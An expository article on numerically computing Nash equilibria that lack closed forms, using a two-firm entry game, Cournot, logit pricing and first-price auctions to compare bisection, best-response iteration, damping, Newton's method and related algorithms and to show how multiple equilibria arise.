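# Computing game equilibria that have no formula, and checking numerically that they are unique

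## When does an equilibrium have no formula, and what is computed instead?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each player's result depends on what the others choose. Its central concept, the Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. Economists use equilibria to predict how firms set prices, how bidders behave in auctions and which companies will enter a market.

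Textbook examples usually have an equilibrium that can be written as a formula, but in many research models the equilibrium equations cannot be solved algebraically. The researcher then chooses values for the model's parameters, such as costs, and uses a computer to find an equilibrium for those values. The result holds only for those values, and the equations may have other solutions that the computer did not find.

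### Games, best responses and a case that algebra can solve

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A strategy is a player's complete plan. It can be a single action, a lottery over several actions, or a rule that picks an action for each thing the player might know. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against given strategies of the others. In an equilibrium every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. McKelvey and McLennan (1996), in *Computation of Equilibria in Finite Games*, write this as an inequality: a set of strategies $p^*$ is an equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $p_i$,

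$$u_i(p_i, p^*_{-i}) \le u_i(p^*),$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff and $p^*_{-i}$ stands for the equilibrium strategies of everyone else.

The Cournot duopoly is an easy case. Two firms make the same product, and each chooses how much to produce, $q_1$ and $q_2$. The more they make together, the lower the price: $A - B(q_1+q_2)$. Each unit costs $c$ to make, with $c$ below $A$. The letters $A$, $B$ and $c$ are parameters, numbers that the modeller sets, while $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the unknowns. Firm 1's profit is

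$$(A - B(q_1+q_2) - c)\,q_1.$$

Seen as a function of $q_1$ alone, this is a parabola that opens downwards, so its top is where the slope is zero. That gives the first-order condition $A - c - 2Bq_1 - Bq_2 = 0$, which rearranges into firm 1's best response, $q_1 = (A - c - Bq_2)/(2B)$. Firm 2's condition is the same with the labels swapped. Subtracting one condition from the other leaves $q_1 = q_2$, and putting that back gives

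$$q_1 = q_2 = \frac{A-c}{3B}.$$

With $A = 10$, $B = 1$ and $c = 1$, each firm makes 3 units, the price is 4 and each firm earns 9. The formula also covers other parameter values, and it gives an equilibrium whenever $A$ exceeds $c$. Each step of the algebra left only one possibility, so there is no other equilibrium in which both firms produce. There is also none in which a firm produces nothing, because a firm can still profit from selling something when its rival makes the monopoly output, $(A-c)/(2B)$. The effect of a cost increase on output also follows directly from the formula.

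### The entry game

A small change in the subject matter can leave an equilibrium with no formula. Suppose two firms decide at the same moment whether to enter a market. A firm that stays out earns nothing. Firm $i$ earns $a_i$ if it enters alone and $a_i - d$ if its rival also enters, so $d$ is the loss from the rival's entry. Each firm also has a private shock $e_i$, an extra gain or loss from entering, such as the gain from a cheap lease. A firm knows its own shock but only the probability distribution of its rival's. The shocks follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, for which the probability of a shock below $x$ is $L(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$.

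Firm $i$ cannot see whether its rival will enter. If it puts the probability at $p_j$, its expected payoff from entering is $a_i - d\,p_j + e_i$, and it enters when this is above zero, that is, when its shock is larger than $-(a_i - d\,p_j)$. Since the bell curve is symmetric, the probability of such a shock is $L(a_i - d\,p_j)$. In equilibrium each firm's belief about the other is correct, and so

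$$p_1 = L(a_1 - d\,p_2), \qquad p_2 = L(a_2 - d\,p_1).$$

Economists estimate games of this form from data. *Estimating Static Models of Strategic Interactions* (Bajari, Hong and colleagues, 2005) derives the same logistic equation for any number of firms, and cites earlier work on airlines entering city markets as the typical use. *Penalized Sieve Estimation of Structural Models* (Luo and Sang, 2022) fits the two-firm version to Walmart and Kmart in 1,997 counties, with a separate $d$ for each chain. The estimates of $d$ are 0.50 for Walmart and −1.95 for Kmart. Taken at face value, the negative figure means that Kmart did better where Walmart was present, though the paper offers the model as a simplified illustration of its method. With these estimates, the two equations give entry probabilities of about 0.50 for Walmart and 0.13 for Kmart in a county with average retail sales. These probabilities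 were found by trying values and correcting them until both equations held, rather than from a formula.

### Why algebra fails

If $d$ is zero, each firm's decision is its own affair and $p_i = L(a_i)$ is a formula. Once $d$ is anything else, substituting one equation into the other gives

$$p_1 = L\big(a_1 - d\,L(a_2 - d\,p_1)\big),$$

with the unknown on both sides, and on the right inside an exponential that is itself inside an exponential. Two identical firms have a simpler equation if they also behave identically, $p = L(a - d\,p)$, but that does not help much. Taking logarithms turns it into $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - d\,p$, where $p$ stands inside a logarithm on one side and outside it on the other.

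This is more than a failure of ingenuity, although the proof has a gap in it. Chow, in *What is a closed-form number?*, proposes that a number has a closed form if one can build it from zero in finitely many steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, exponentials and logarithms. Chow also reports a theorem by Ferng-Ching Lin on numbers $x$ that satisfy a polynomial equation in $x$ and $e^x$. If that polynomial contains both and does not factor, a nonzero solution $x$ has no closed form. The theorem fits the symmetric entry game. Write $x = a - d\,p$ and $y = e^x$, and the equilibrium condition becomes

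$$(a - x)(1 + y) - d\,y = 0,$$

which does not factor unless $d = 0$. So for rational $a$ and $d$ there is no closed form, with one exception: when $a = d/2$ the solution is $x = 0$, and $p$ is exactly one half. The gap is that Lin's theorem assumes Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about how far numbers and their exponentials can be algebraically related. *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (2026), a paper on neural networks from October 2026, still has to take the conjecture as an assumption.

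One option is to name the solution, as mathematicians did with the Lambert function $W$, defined as the solution of $W e^W = x$. This function solves some pricing problems. Luo and Sang use it to rewrite the condition for a single seller's best price $P$, $\alpha(P - c) = 1 + e^{\xi - \alpha P}$, where the unknown again appears both inside and outside an exponential. The entry game needs a more general relative of $W$, and its result shows that naming a solution can help very little.

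Suppose $a_1 = a_2 = 3$ and $d = 6$. One equilibrium is $p_1 = p_2 = 1/2$. There are also asymmetric equilibria with $p_2 = 1 - p_1$, in which $p_1$ solves $p = L(6p - 3)$. Setting $m = 2p - 1$ turns this into $m = \tanh(1.5\,m)$, an equation that also appears in a physical model of magnets. *New applications of the Lambert and generalized Lambert functions* (Barsan, 2016) solves it with a generalised Lambert function, written as an infinite series. For this game the first three partial sums are 0.900, 0.876 and 0.867, and the series converges to 0.859. A computer has to add up the terms, and it could solve the original equation instead. The solution $m = 0.859$ gives entry probabilities of 0.929 for one firm and 0.071 for the other, and swapping the firms gives another equilibrium.

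Polynomials can be an obstacle as well as exponentials. In games with finitely many actions, the equilibrium conditions are polynomials. McKelvey and McLennan point out that with two players these reduce to linear equations, which a computer can solve exactly. With three or more players the degree rises, and the equilibrium probabilities may be irrational even if every payoff is a whole number.

Without a formula, the researcher cannot see the equilibrium at all parameter values at once. For two identical firms with $a = 1$, the symmetric entry probability is 0.731 at $d = 0$, 0.599 at $d = 1$, 0.500 at $d = 2$ and 0.429 at $d = 3$. Each value after the first comes from solving a separate equation. Finding the value at $d = 1.5$ takes another run, and the four values don't prove that the probability falls everywhere between them. A short argument proves it in this model, since the left side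 of $p = L(a - d\,p)$ rises with $p$ while a larger $d$ lowers the right side. Bigger models often lack such an argument.

### Three ways to write the problem

Three forms of the equilibrium conditions are commonly used for computation. They have the same solutions in the entry game, but they lead to different methods.

The fixed-point form uses a mapping from any pair of strategies to the best responses to them. In the entry game, it sends $(p_1, p_2)$ to $(L(a_1 - d\,p_2),\ L(a_2 - d\,p_1))$. An equilibrium is a fixed point, a pair that the mapping sends to itself. One can therefore look for an equilibrium by applying the mapping repeatedly and checking whether the values converge.

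First-order conditions start from the payoffs instead. A firm in the entry game chooses a cutoff $t$ and enters when its shock is above $t$. The slope of its expected payoff in $t$ is $-(a_i - d\,p_j + t)$ times the height of the bell curve at $t$. The slope is zero at $t = -(a_i - d\,p_j)$, which is the rule found above. It is positive below that point and negative above it, so the point is a maximum. In general, a zero slope alone doesn't show that a choice is best, because a payoff also has zero slope at a minimum or at the top of a lower peak.

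A first-order condition can also fail at a true equilibrium if a best response lies at the edge of the allowed range. Suppose the second Cournot firm has a unit cost of 7 while the first still has 1, with $A = 10$ and $B = 1$. Solving the two first-order conditions gives the second firm an output of −1. In the actual equilibrium, the first firm makes 4.5 units and the second makes none, because its payoff slopes downward at zero. Such cases require that either a firm's output is positive and the slope of its payoff is zero, or its output is zero and the slope is not positive. This is called a complementarity problem.

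The residual form moves every term of each equilibrium equation to one side. For the entry game the residuals are $p_1 - L(a_1 - d\,p_2)$ and $p_2 - L(a_2 - d\,p_1)$, and an equilibrium is a point where both are zero. Luo and Sang use the fixed-point form together with the residual form, and their estimator penalizes candidate solutions according to the size of the residual. For finite games, McKelvey and McLennan give a version with a single function, the sum of the squares of what each player could gain by switching to each available action. This function is never negative and is zero exactly at the equilibria, so one can find equilibria by searching for its lowest points.

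### What the unknown is

A strategy in the entry game is a rule that depends on the firm's private shock, but the rule is simple enough for one probability per firm to summarize it, so the unknown is two numbers. *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (Jeong, 2025) shows that a similar simplification can work in a more realistic entry game, where firms do not know even their own shocks and pay for information about them. A strategy is then an entry probability for every possible shock, yet the equilibrium still reduces to two average probabilities, although the mapping now contains an integral.

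Auctions do not usually allow such a shortcut. Each bidder privately knows what the object is worth to them, and a strategy is a bid for every possible value, so computing an equilibrium means finding an entire curve for each bidder.

Games played over time can have many unknowns. Two firms that each have ten possible levels of capacity can be in 100 states. A common solution concept is the Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's action depends only on the current state. To choose its actions, a firm also needs the value of each state, meaning the total payoff it can expect from there on. With one action and one value per firm in each state, there are 400 interdependent unknowns. For games where firms also have private shocks, *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) recommends replacing each strategy with the probability of each action in each state, which turns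 the equilibrium into a fixed point again. Luo and Sang describe dynamic games and auctions whose bidders differ as notoriously difficult to solve.

### Existence, computation and uniqueness

Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. The proof applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which allows a mapping to return a whole set of best responses instead of a single one. The entry game needs only Brouwer's older theorem that a continuous mapping from a square into itself leaves at least one point where it was. The best responses $L(a_1 - d\,p_2)$ and $L(a_2 - d\,p_1)$ vary continuously and always lie between 0 and 1, so an equilibrium exists for every choice of $a_1$, $a_2$ and $d$.

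These theorems do not locate the equilibrium. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) notes that Nash's proof is non-constructive and that finding an equilibrium is hard in the worst case, even with two players. Whether a computer has found one must therefore be checked separately, and rounding makes this check delicate because a computed point normally satisfies the equations only up to a small residual.

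The theorems also don't limit the number of equilibria. The textbook chapter *Nash Equilibrium* gives an example in which two players each pick one of two actions. If both pick the first, they earn 3 and 2; if both pick the second, they earn 2 and 3. If they fail to match, they earn 1 each or nothing, depending on who picked what. Both matching outcomes are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, the players choose at random, one picking the first action with probability 3/4 and the other with probability 1/4. Each then earns 1.5 on average, less than in either matching outcome.

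The entry game with $a_1 = a_2 = 3$ and $d = 6$ also has three equilibria. In one, each firm enters with probability one half. In the other two, one firm almost always enters and the other almost never does. A researcher who assumes that identical firms behave identically will find only the first. An algorithm that starts from equal probabilities and repeatedly applies the best-response mapping to both firms at once never reaches the other two, because the probabilities stay equal at every step. It also misses the first unless it starts at exactly one half, since from any other equal start both probabilities end up alternating together between about 0.07 and 0.93. The residuals at the first equilibrium are exactly zero, so they do not reveal that the other two exist.

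With $a_1 = a_2 = 1$ and $d = 1$, however, the only equilibrium is 0.599 for both firms, because each firm's response to the other is too weak for a second solution to arise. So a proof of uniqueness at one setting does not guarantee uniqueness at another, and Bajari and colleagues write that, outside special examples, algebra cannot even determine how many solutions there are. Su (2014), in *Estimating discrete-choice games of incomplete information*, observes that equilibria can appear or vanish as the parameters vary, which can cause jumps in the likelihood, the function that statisticians maximise to fit such a game to data.

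## How does a computer solve an equilibrium equation?

Most methods start from a guess and apply the same rule repeatedly until the values settle. The rules differ in speed, and in a game with several equilibria they can lead to different ones. For example, the entry game with $a_1 = a_2 = 3$ and $d = 6$ has three equilibria: (0.5, 0.5), (0.929, 0.071) and (0.071, 0.929).

### Bisection

Bisection solves one equation in one unknown, written as $f(p) = 0$. It starts with two points, $l$ and $h$, where $f$ has opposite signs. If $f$ is continuous, $f$ is zero somewhere between them. Each step computes $f$ at the midpoint $(l+h)/2$ and keeps the half whose ends still have opposite signs. After $n$ steps the interval has length $(h-l)/2^n$, so 34 steps shrink an interval of length 1 to less than $10^{-10}$.

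If the two firms behave identically, the equation is $f(p) = p - L(3-6p) = 0$. The function is −0.953 at $p=0$ and 0.953 at $p=1$, and it is exactly zero at the first midpoint, $p=0.5$. Since $f$ increases throughout this interval, there is no other solution. A researcher can therefore report a unique symmetric equilibrium, but not a unique equilibrium, because the game has two others that the assumption of symmetry excludes.

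Bisection can find the asymmetric equilibria if the researcher stops assuming that $p_1 = p_2$ and substitutes one firm's condition into the other's, which gives $f(p_1) = p_1 - L(3 - 6L(3-6p_1))$. On the interval from 0 to 1, the first midpoint is again 0.5, which is a solution, so the search ends there. Between 0 and 0.4, $f$ goes from −0.062 to 0.106, and the search narrows to 0–0.2, 0–0.1, 0.05–0.1 and 0.05–0.075 as it approaches 0.0707. Bisection is very reliable, but it finds a solution only in the interval it starts with. The substitution also stops working in larger games, where the equations rarely reduce to one.

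### Best-response iteration

Best-response iteration replaces each strategy by the best response to the current ones. Both firms can move at once,

$$p_1^{k+1} = L(3 - 6p_2^{k}), \qquad p_2^{k+1} = L(3 - 6p_1^{k}),$$

or they can take turns, so that firm 2 responds to firm 1's new value:

$$p_1^{k+1} = L(3 - 6p_2^{k}), \qquad p_2^{k+1} = L(3 - 6p_1^{k+1}).$$

Numerical analysts know these as the Jacobi and Gauss–Seidel schemes.

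Suppose the firms take turns responding to each other, starting from $p_2 = 0.4$. Firm 1 responds with 0.646 and firm 2 with 0.294. The next responses are 0.774 and 0.162, then 0.884 and 0.091, and the pair $(p_1, p_2)$ converges to (0.929, 0.071). A slightly lower $p_2$ raises $p_1$, which lowers $p_2$ further. Starting from $p_2 = 0.6$ leads to (0.071, 0.929).

If both firms move at once from (0.4, 0.4), the same numbers appear, but both firms have the same probability in each round. Both go to 0.646, then 0.294, then 0.774, and eventually alternate between 0.07 and 0.93. These are the two entry probabilities of the asymmetric equilibrium, but the firms don't reach it because their probabilities are always equal. Simultaneous moves do reach an asymmetric equilibrium if one firm starts above one half and the other below.

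The slopes of the best responses explain this. When the rival's probability rises a little, firm $i$'s best response changes by $-d\,p_i(1-p_i)$ times as much. At (0.5, 0.5) that factor is $-6 \times 0.25 = -1.5$, so one simultaneous round multiplies a small pair of errors by the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1.5 \\ -1.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If both firms' choices are too high by $\epsilon$, both are too low by $1.5\epsilon$ a round later, and the swings keep growing. If firm 1's choice is too high by $\epsilon$ and firm 2's is too low by $\epsilon$, the errors keep their signs and grow to $1.5\epsilon$, so the choices move further apart. The factors −1.5 and +1.5 are the eigenvalues of $M$, the numbers by which $M$ multiplies errors in these two directions.

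In general, an equilibrium is stable under best-response iteration, meaning that the iteration returns to it from nearby points, if every eigenvalue of this matrix is smaller than 1 in absolute value. The largest of these absolute values, called the spectral radius, also determines how fast the iteration converges. At (0.929, 0.071) the eigenvalues are ±0.394, so each simultaneous round leaves about 39 per cent of the error. When the firms take turns, a full round leaves $0.394^2$, or about 16 per cent. This convergence is linear, so each round adds roughly the same number of correct digits.

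A stronger condition gives convergence from every starting point. The logistic function's slope is never more than 1/4, so no best response in the entry game has a slope steeper than $d/4$. When $d$ is between −4 and 4, each round is therefore a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the distance between any two points by at least a fixed factor. With $a_1 = a_2 = 1$ and $d = 1$, the first four rounds from a start at one half give 0.622, 0.593, 0.600 and 0.599. For two-player games, Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan (2018), in *An Adjustment Process-based Algorithm with Error Bounds for Approximating a Nash Equilibrium*, point out that it is enough for the two best responses, applied one after the other, to form a contraction.

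Instability also affects estimation from data. Nested pseudo likelihood, a common procedure, alternates between estimating the parameters with the players' choice probabilities held fixed and updating those probabilities with the equilibrium mapping. In *Sequential Estimation of Structural Models With a Fixed Point Constraint*, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2012) show that this procedure may not converge to a consistent estimator, one that approaches the true value as the data grow, if the mapping is not a contraction near the fixed point. They propose alternative sequential procedures. Su avoids iterating on the mapping by estimating the parameters and equilibrium probabilities together, with the equilibrium equations as constraints.

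### Damping

A damped iteration moves only part of the way to the best response:

$$p^{k+1} = (1-\omega)\,p^k + \omega\,\mathrm{BR}(p^k), \qquad 0 < \omega < 1,$$

where $\mathrm{BR}$ is the best-response mapping and $\omega$ the share of the step taken. It turns an eigenvalue $\lambda$ into $1 + \omega(\lambda - 1)$. At (0.5, 0.5) the eigenvalue −1.5 becomes $1 - 2.5\omega$, which is smaller than 1 in absolute value for any $\omega$ below 0.8 and is zero at $\omega = 0.4$. So damping stops the swings. From (0.4, 0.4) with $\omega = 0.4$, both firms move to 0.498 and then to 0.500.

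The eigenvalue +1.5 becomes $1 + 0.5\omega$, which is above 1 for any step size $\omega > 0$, so a smaller step only makes the firms drift apart more slowly. With $\omega = 0.4$, an iteration started at (0.41, 0.40) first moves to (0.504, 0.493), close to the symmetric equilibrium. It is at about (0.53, 0.47) after ten rounds and (0.929, 0.071) after fifty. Someone who stopped after the first few rounds could easily think the iteration was converging slowly to one half.

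The cure for an eigenvalue above 1 is to step away from the best response. Caruso and colleagues prove convergence for such a scheme in a class of two-player games that have exactly one equilibrium. If $\rho(x)$ is player 1's best response to player 2's best response to $x$, Caruso and colleagues set

$$x^{k+1} = \delta x^k - (\delta - 1)\,\rho(x^k), \qquad \delta > 1.$$

In one example, two players choose $x$ and $y$ and have payoffs $-x^2 + 4xy$ and $-y^2 + 6xy$. Their best responses are $x = 2y$ and $y = 3x$, and combining them gives $\rho(x) = 6x$. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). Ordinary iteration, which replaces $x$ with $\rho(x)$, multiplies the error by 6 each round, and the error also grows under any amount of damping. With $\delta = 1.15$, the update $\delta x + (1 - \delta)\rho(x)$ multiplies the error by $1.15 - 0.15 \times 6 = 0.25$ each round, so the iteration converges.

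The theorem doesn't cover the entry game because it requires $\rho$ to spread points apart everywhere, and $\rho$ draws them together near the game's asymmetric equilibria. The formula still works near the equilibrium at one half, where the slope of $\rho$ is 2.25 and $\delta = 1.8$ makes the error factor zero. Starting from $p_1 = 0.4$, the next values are 0.484 and 0.4999. With the same $\delta$, the iteration moves away from the asymmetric equilibria, where the error factor is about 1.68.

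### Newton's method

Newton's method works on the residuals, here $p_1 - L(3-6p_2)$ and $p_2 - L(3-6p_1)$. Call the pair $F(p)$, and let $J(p)$ be its Jacobian, the table of its partial derivatives:

$$J(p) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 6s_1 \\ 6s_2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad s_i = L_i(1-L_i),$$

where $L_i$ is firm $i$'s best response at the current point. The update is

$$p^{k+1} = p^k - J(p^k)^{-1}F(p^k).$$

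Newton's method replaces each curved equation with its tangent at the current point and jumps to where the tangents meet. From (0.8, 0.2), the first jump overshoots to (1.016, −0.016), which is not a valid pair of probabilities. The next three jumps give $p_1$ values of 0.9371, 0.9294 and 0.9293. The errors in $p_1$ after the four jumps are about 0.09, 0.008, 0.0001 and $10^{-8}$, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each step, which is called quadratic convergence.

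Newton's method requires smooth equations, a starting point close enough to the solution, and a Jacobian with a nonzero determinant at the solution. The size of the eigenvalues of $M$ does not matter. At (0.5, 0.5) the determinant is $1 - 2.25 = -1.25$, and Newton's method converges to that equilibrium. No damped best-response iteration can do so from a typical start.

The method is erratic far from a solution. The Jacobian is singular at about (0.72, 0.28), and near there the tangents are almost parallel and meet a long way off. From (0.7, 0.3) the first step goes to (−0.32, 1.32), and the iteration ends at (0.071, 0.929), the equilibrium in which the other firm enters. Cutting the values back to lie between 0 and 1 gives the same result. *Survey of Methods for Solving Systems of Nonlinear Equations, Part I* (Kotsireas, Pardalos and colleagues, 2022) includes a common safeguard in its description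 of the method, which is to shorten the step until the residuals fall. Half a step is short enough here, but the iteration still ends at (0.071, 0.929).

The four rules give these results from the same starting points, with firm 1 moving first when the firms take turns and $\omega = 0.4$ for damping:

| Start | Taking turns | Both at once | Both at once, damped | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4) | (0.929, 0.071) | cycle | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
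| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.929, 0.071) | (0.929, 0.071) | (0.929, 0.071) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.7, 0.3) | (0.929, 0.071) | (0.929, 0.071) | (0.929, 0.071) | (0.071, 0.929) |
| (0.8, 0.2) | (0.929, 0.071) | (0.929, 0.071) | (0.929, 0.071) | (0.929, 0.071) |

Every cell uses the same game and only the rule and the starting point change, so the equilibrium that a program prints depends partly on the program. If best-response iteration were run from a thousand random points, practically none of the runs would end at the equilibrium (0.5, 0.5). This kind of iteration also cannot reach some equilibria of games played over time.

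Newton's method also needs derivatives, and a program often approximates them by moving one unknown by a small $h$ and dividing the change in the residual by $h$. Suppose a subroutine returns $L$ rounded to six decimals and $h$ is $10^{-8}$. Near one half the true slope of $L(3-6p)$ is −1.5, so the true change is $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ in size, much smaller than the rounding unit of $10^{-6}$. The computed slope is almost always 0 and occasionally −100. To avoid this, $h$ has to be large compared with the error in the function. An exact formula for the derivative also avoids the problem. Broyden's method, also in the survey, computes or guesses the Jacobian once and then corrects it after each step using the observed change in the residuals. Kotsireas and colleagues caution that none of the root-finding methods they cover converges on every system of equations.

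### Strategies at a limit

For a firm that may produce nothing, complementarity conditions replace the first-order condition. With $q$ for the firm's output and $g$ for the slope of its profit in $q$, they are

$$q \ge 0, \qquad -g \ge 0, \qquad q\,g = 0.$$

The same conditions hold for a price that cannot go below zero.

An equation solver cannot handle inequalities directly, but one function can combine all three conditions. The Fischer–Burmeister function,

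$$\phi(x, y) = x + y - \sqrt{x^2 + y^2},$$

is zero exactly when $x$ and $y$ are both at least zero and their product is zero. Take the Cournot example with unit costs of 1 and 7. At the true equilibrium, firm 2 makes nothing and its profit slope is −1.5, so $\phi(0, 1.5) = 0$. At the false solution with an output of −1 and a slope of zero, $\phi(-1, 0) = -2$, and the solver rejects it.

The function $\phi$ has a kink at $x = y = 0$, where it has no derivative. The solution is at this kink when a firm is exactly indifferent about making its first unit, which in the Cournot example happens at a cost of 5.5. Adding a small term under the root, to give $\sqrt{x^2 + y^2 + 2\varepsilon^2}$, removes the kink and changes the condition $xy = 0$ to $xy = \varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the cost back at 7, firm 2 makes about 0.00007 units instead of none. One can then solve the problem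 repeatedly, reducing $\varepsilon$ each time.

Buttler and Akchurina, in *Nash Equilibria in Normal Games via Optimization Methods*, apply the function to games with finitely many actions. For each action, $x$ is its probability and $y$ is the amount by which its payoff falls short of what the player currently earns. They solve the resulting equations with the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, a relative of Newton's method that reduces the sum of squared residuals. The payoffs in their tests lay between −100 and 100 and the probabilities between 0 and 1, so errors in payoffs can dominate the sum, and the solver may reduce them while leaving probabilities that are negative or don't add up to 1. To prevent this, they multiply each group of terms by a balancing factor.

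They also start with the system that has the kink, which leads more reliably to an equilibrium, and then switch to a smoother one, which only requires the product $xy$ to be zero and refines the result quickly. Starting with the smoother system could lead to a wrong answer, because every combination of single actions solves it, including those that are not equilibria.

The tests used 100 random games of each size. When the algorithm started only from equal probabilities on every action, it solved 91 per cent of games with two players and two actions each, but only 14 per cent of those with two players and ten actions each. When it could also start from every combination in which each player chooses a single action, stopping at the first equilibrium it found, it solved 95 per cent of the ten-action games. The extra starting points raised the success rate from 21 to 100 per cent in games with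 three players and seven actions each. A failed run is therefore weak evidence about a game, and each successful run returned only one equilibrium.

### The form of the equation: prices under logit demand

Equations with the same solutions can behave very differently under iteration. One example comes from the logit model of demand, in which each consumer buys either one product or nothing, and the probability of buying a product falls smoothly as its price rises.

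Take a single seller with a unit cost of 1 and let $s(p)$ be the probability that a consumer buys at price $p$. With the price coefficient set to 1, the first-order condition is $(p - 1)(1 - s(p)) = 1$. It can be rearranged into a fixed-point equation in two ways:

$$p = 1 + \frac{1}{1 - s(p)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad p = 2 + (p-1)\,s(p).$$

Suppose the product is attractive enough that the best price is 4, at which two thirds of consumers buy. Starting from 3.9, iterating the left-hand equation gives 4.21, 3.62, 4.92 and 2.80, and eventually alternates between 2.00 and 16.78. Iterating the right-hand equation gives 3.997 and then 4.000. It also converges to 4 from a starting price of 10, passing through 2.04, 2.98, 3.67 and 3.97.

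The seller has only one best price, so multiple solutions can't be causing the swings. The left-hand version has slope $-s/(1-s)$ at the solution, which is −2 here, and its iteration is unstable whenever more than half of consumers buy the product. In the right-hand version, the term $(p-1)s(p)$ is the seller's profit per consumer. Its slope is zero at the best price, so the error factor is zero and convergence is faster than linear.

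*Fixed-Point Approaches to Computing Bertrand-Nash Equilibrium Prices Under Mixed-Logit Demand* (Morrow and Skerlos, 2010) derives both equations for any number of firms and products, with consumers who differ in their tastes. Economists had long used the unstable equation to infer costs from observed prices, and Morrow and Skerlos introduced the stable one. In their experiments, iteration on the older equation did not converge, while iteration on the new one was reliable and fast. They know of no general proof that the new iteration converges.

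Newton's method applied directly to the first-order conditions was slow and unreliable. The slope of profit tends to zero as a price goes to infinity, because nobody buys, so a solver that works by shrinking the slopes can drift towards infinite prices. Morrow and Skerlos illustrate this with the function $x/(1+x^2)$. Its only zero is at $x = 0$, but Newton's method finds it only from starting points within 0.577 of zero. Multiplying by $1+x^2$ leaves the equation $x = 0$, which Newton's method solves in one step from any starting point. Rewriting the pricing conditions in terms of markups has a similar effect. Newton's method became reliable on both fixed-point equations, although it remained slow.

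Most of the computation goes into the Jacobian. In an example with 993 vehicles, approximating it once by changing each price in turn takes about 993 evaluations of the equations, while the new iteration reached equilibrium prices in fewer than 50. Products that almost nobody buys also cause a problem because they make the Jacobian nearly singular. Morrow and Skerlos drop any product whose purchase probability falls below a threshold such as $10^{-10}$. In the 2005 US car market, with about 17 million sales, that threshold excludes only models expected to sell less than one car.

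### Payoffs with several peaks

All these examples have payoffs with a single peak in the player's own strategy. Without that property, an equilibrium in which nobody randomises may not exist. For example, if two players each choose a number between 0 and 1, and one wants the numbers far apart while the other wants them close together, one player will always want to change their number. Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues (2022), in *STay-ON-the-Ridge*, note that even deciding whether such an equilibrium exists is NP-hard for two-player games of this kind with opposed interests, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

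Simple iteration also fails in such games. Under a common rule, each player repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises their payoff. In one test game from Daskalakis and colleagues, this rule ended in the same cycle from every starting point except the equilibrium. In another, it ran to the boundary unless it started close to the solution.

The STON'R algorithm converges from a fixed starting point, provided that the payoff slopes vary smoothly and some technical conditions hold. Each strategy is one or more numbers between 0 and 1. A number meets its condition if the payoff of the player who chooses it has zero slope there, if it is at 0 and the slope is not positive, or if it is at 1 and the slope is not negative. These are the complementarity conditions with an upper limit added. The algorithm starts with every number at 0 and raises the first until it meets its condition.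 It then moves the second while adjusting the first to keep the first's slope at zero, and so on. When a number hits a limit, the algorithm holds it there or returns to an earlier number. The path has only one way forward and one way back at each point, so it can't run into itself and has to end at a solution, even if some steps don't bring it closer.

The entry game is a simple example. The algorithm keeps both probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, where the slopes are well behaved, and starts at (0.01, 0.01). Firm 1's probability rises to its best response, 0.950. Firm 2's probability then rises while firm 1's falls along its best-response curve, until firm 2 is also at its best response, at (0.929, 0.071). If firm 2 goes first, the path leads to the mirror image, (0.071, 0.929). The algorithm is guaranteed to find a solution, but which one it finds depends on the order of the players.

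The original proof covered two players with opposed interests. Kosohorská, Kroupa and Votroubek (2026) observe in *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* that the proof uses only the slopes of the payoffs, so it holds for any number of players with any interests. Their implementation took between 2 and 93 milliseconds on a set of small games from the literature. The theorem guarantees a finite number of steps for any desired accuracy but gives no useful limit on that number. The underlying problem is PPAD-hard, so a fast method for all cases is unlikely.

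The algorithm finds a first-order equilibrium, a point where, judging by the slopes of the payoffs, no player gains by a very small move. This is a true equilibrium if each player's payoff is concave in their own strategy, but otherwise it may not be. In a game between an attacker and a defender, Kosohorská and colleagues report a point at which the attacker plays 0.7 and earns about 0.01, although playing 0 would earn 0.08. In another of their examples, the computed point is (0, 0.497), where even a small deviation can increase a player's payoff. In that game's only equilibrium, both players randomise according to the Cantor distribution, which gives every individual number zero probability.

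## How is a strategy computed when it is a whole function, as in an auction?

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. A bidder who bids their full value gains nothing by winning, so bidders bid less than the object is worth to them. The size of the reduction depends on the bidder's value $v$, so the unknown is a bid function $\beta(v)$ for each bidder. Iteration or Newton's method can find an equilibrium only after these functions are represented by a finite list of numbers.

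### Identical bidders

Suppose $n$ bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution $F$. The equilibrium then has a formula, which Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, state as an expectation. Each bidder bids what they expect the highest rival value to be, given that it is below their own:

$$\beta(v) = \frac{1}{G(v)}\int_0^v y\,dG(y), \qquad G(v) = F(v)^{n-1}.$$

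For values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, this gives $\beta(v) = \frac{n-1}{n}v$. With two bidders, each bids half their value, and with five, each bids 80 per cent of it.

The formula works because everyone uses the same function, so the bidder with the highest value wins. If one bidder tends to have higher values than another, they no longer use the same function. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) notes that such asymmetric auctions generally have no closed-form solution, and that most papers on them cover only two bidders and particular distributions.

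### Two bidders who differ

With different bidders it is easier to work with the inverse bid function $\phi_j(b)$, the value at which bidder $j$ bids $b$. Bidder $j$ bids less than $b$ when their value is below $\phi_j(b)$, which has probability $F_j(\phi_j(b))$. Bidder $i$, with value $v$, therefore expects to earn

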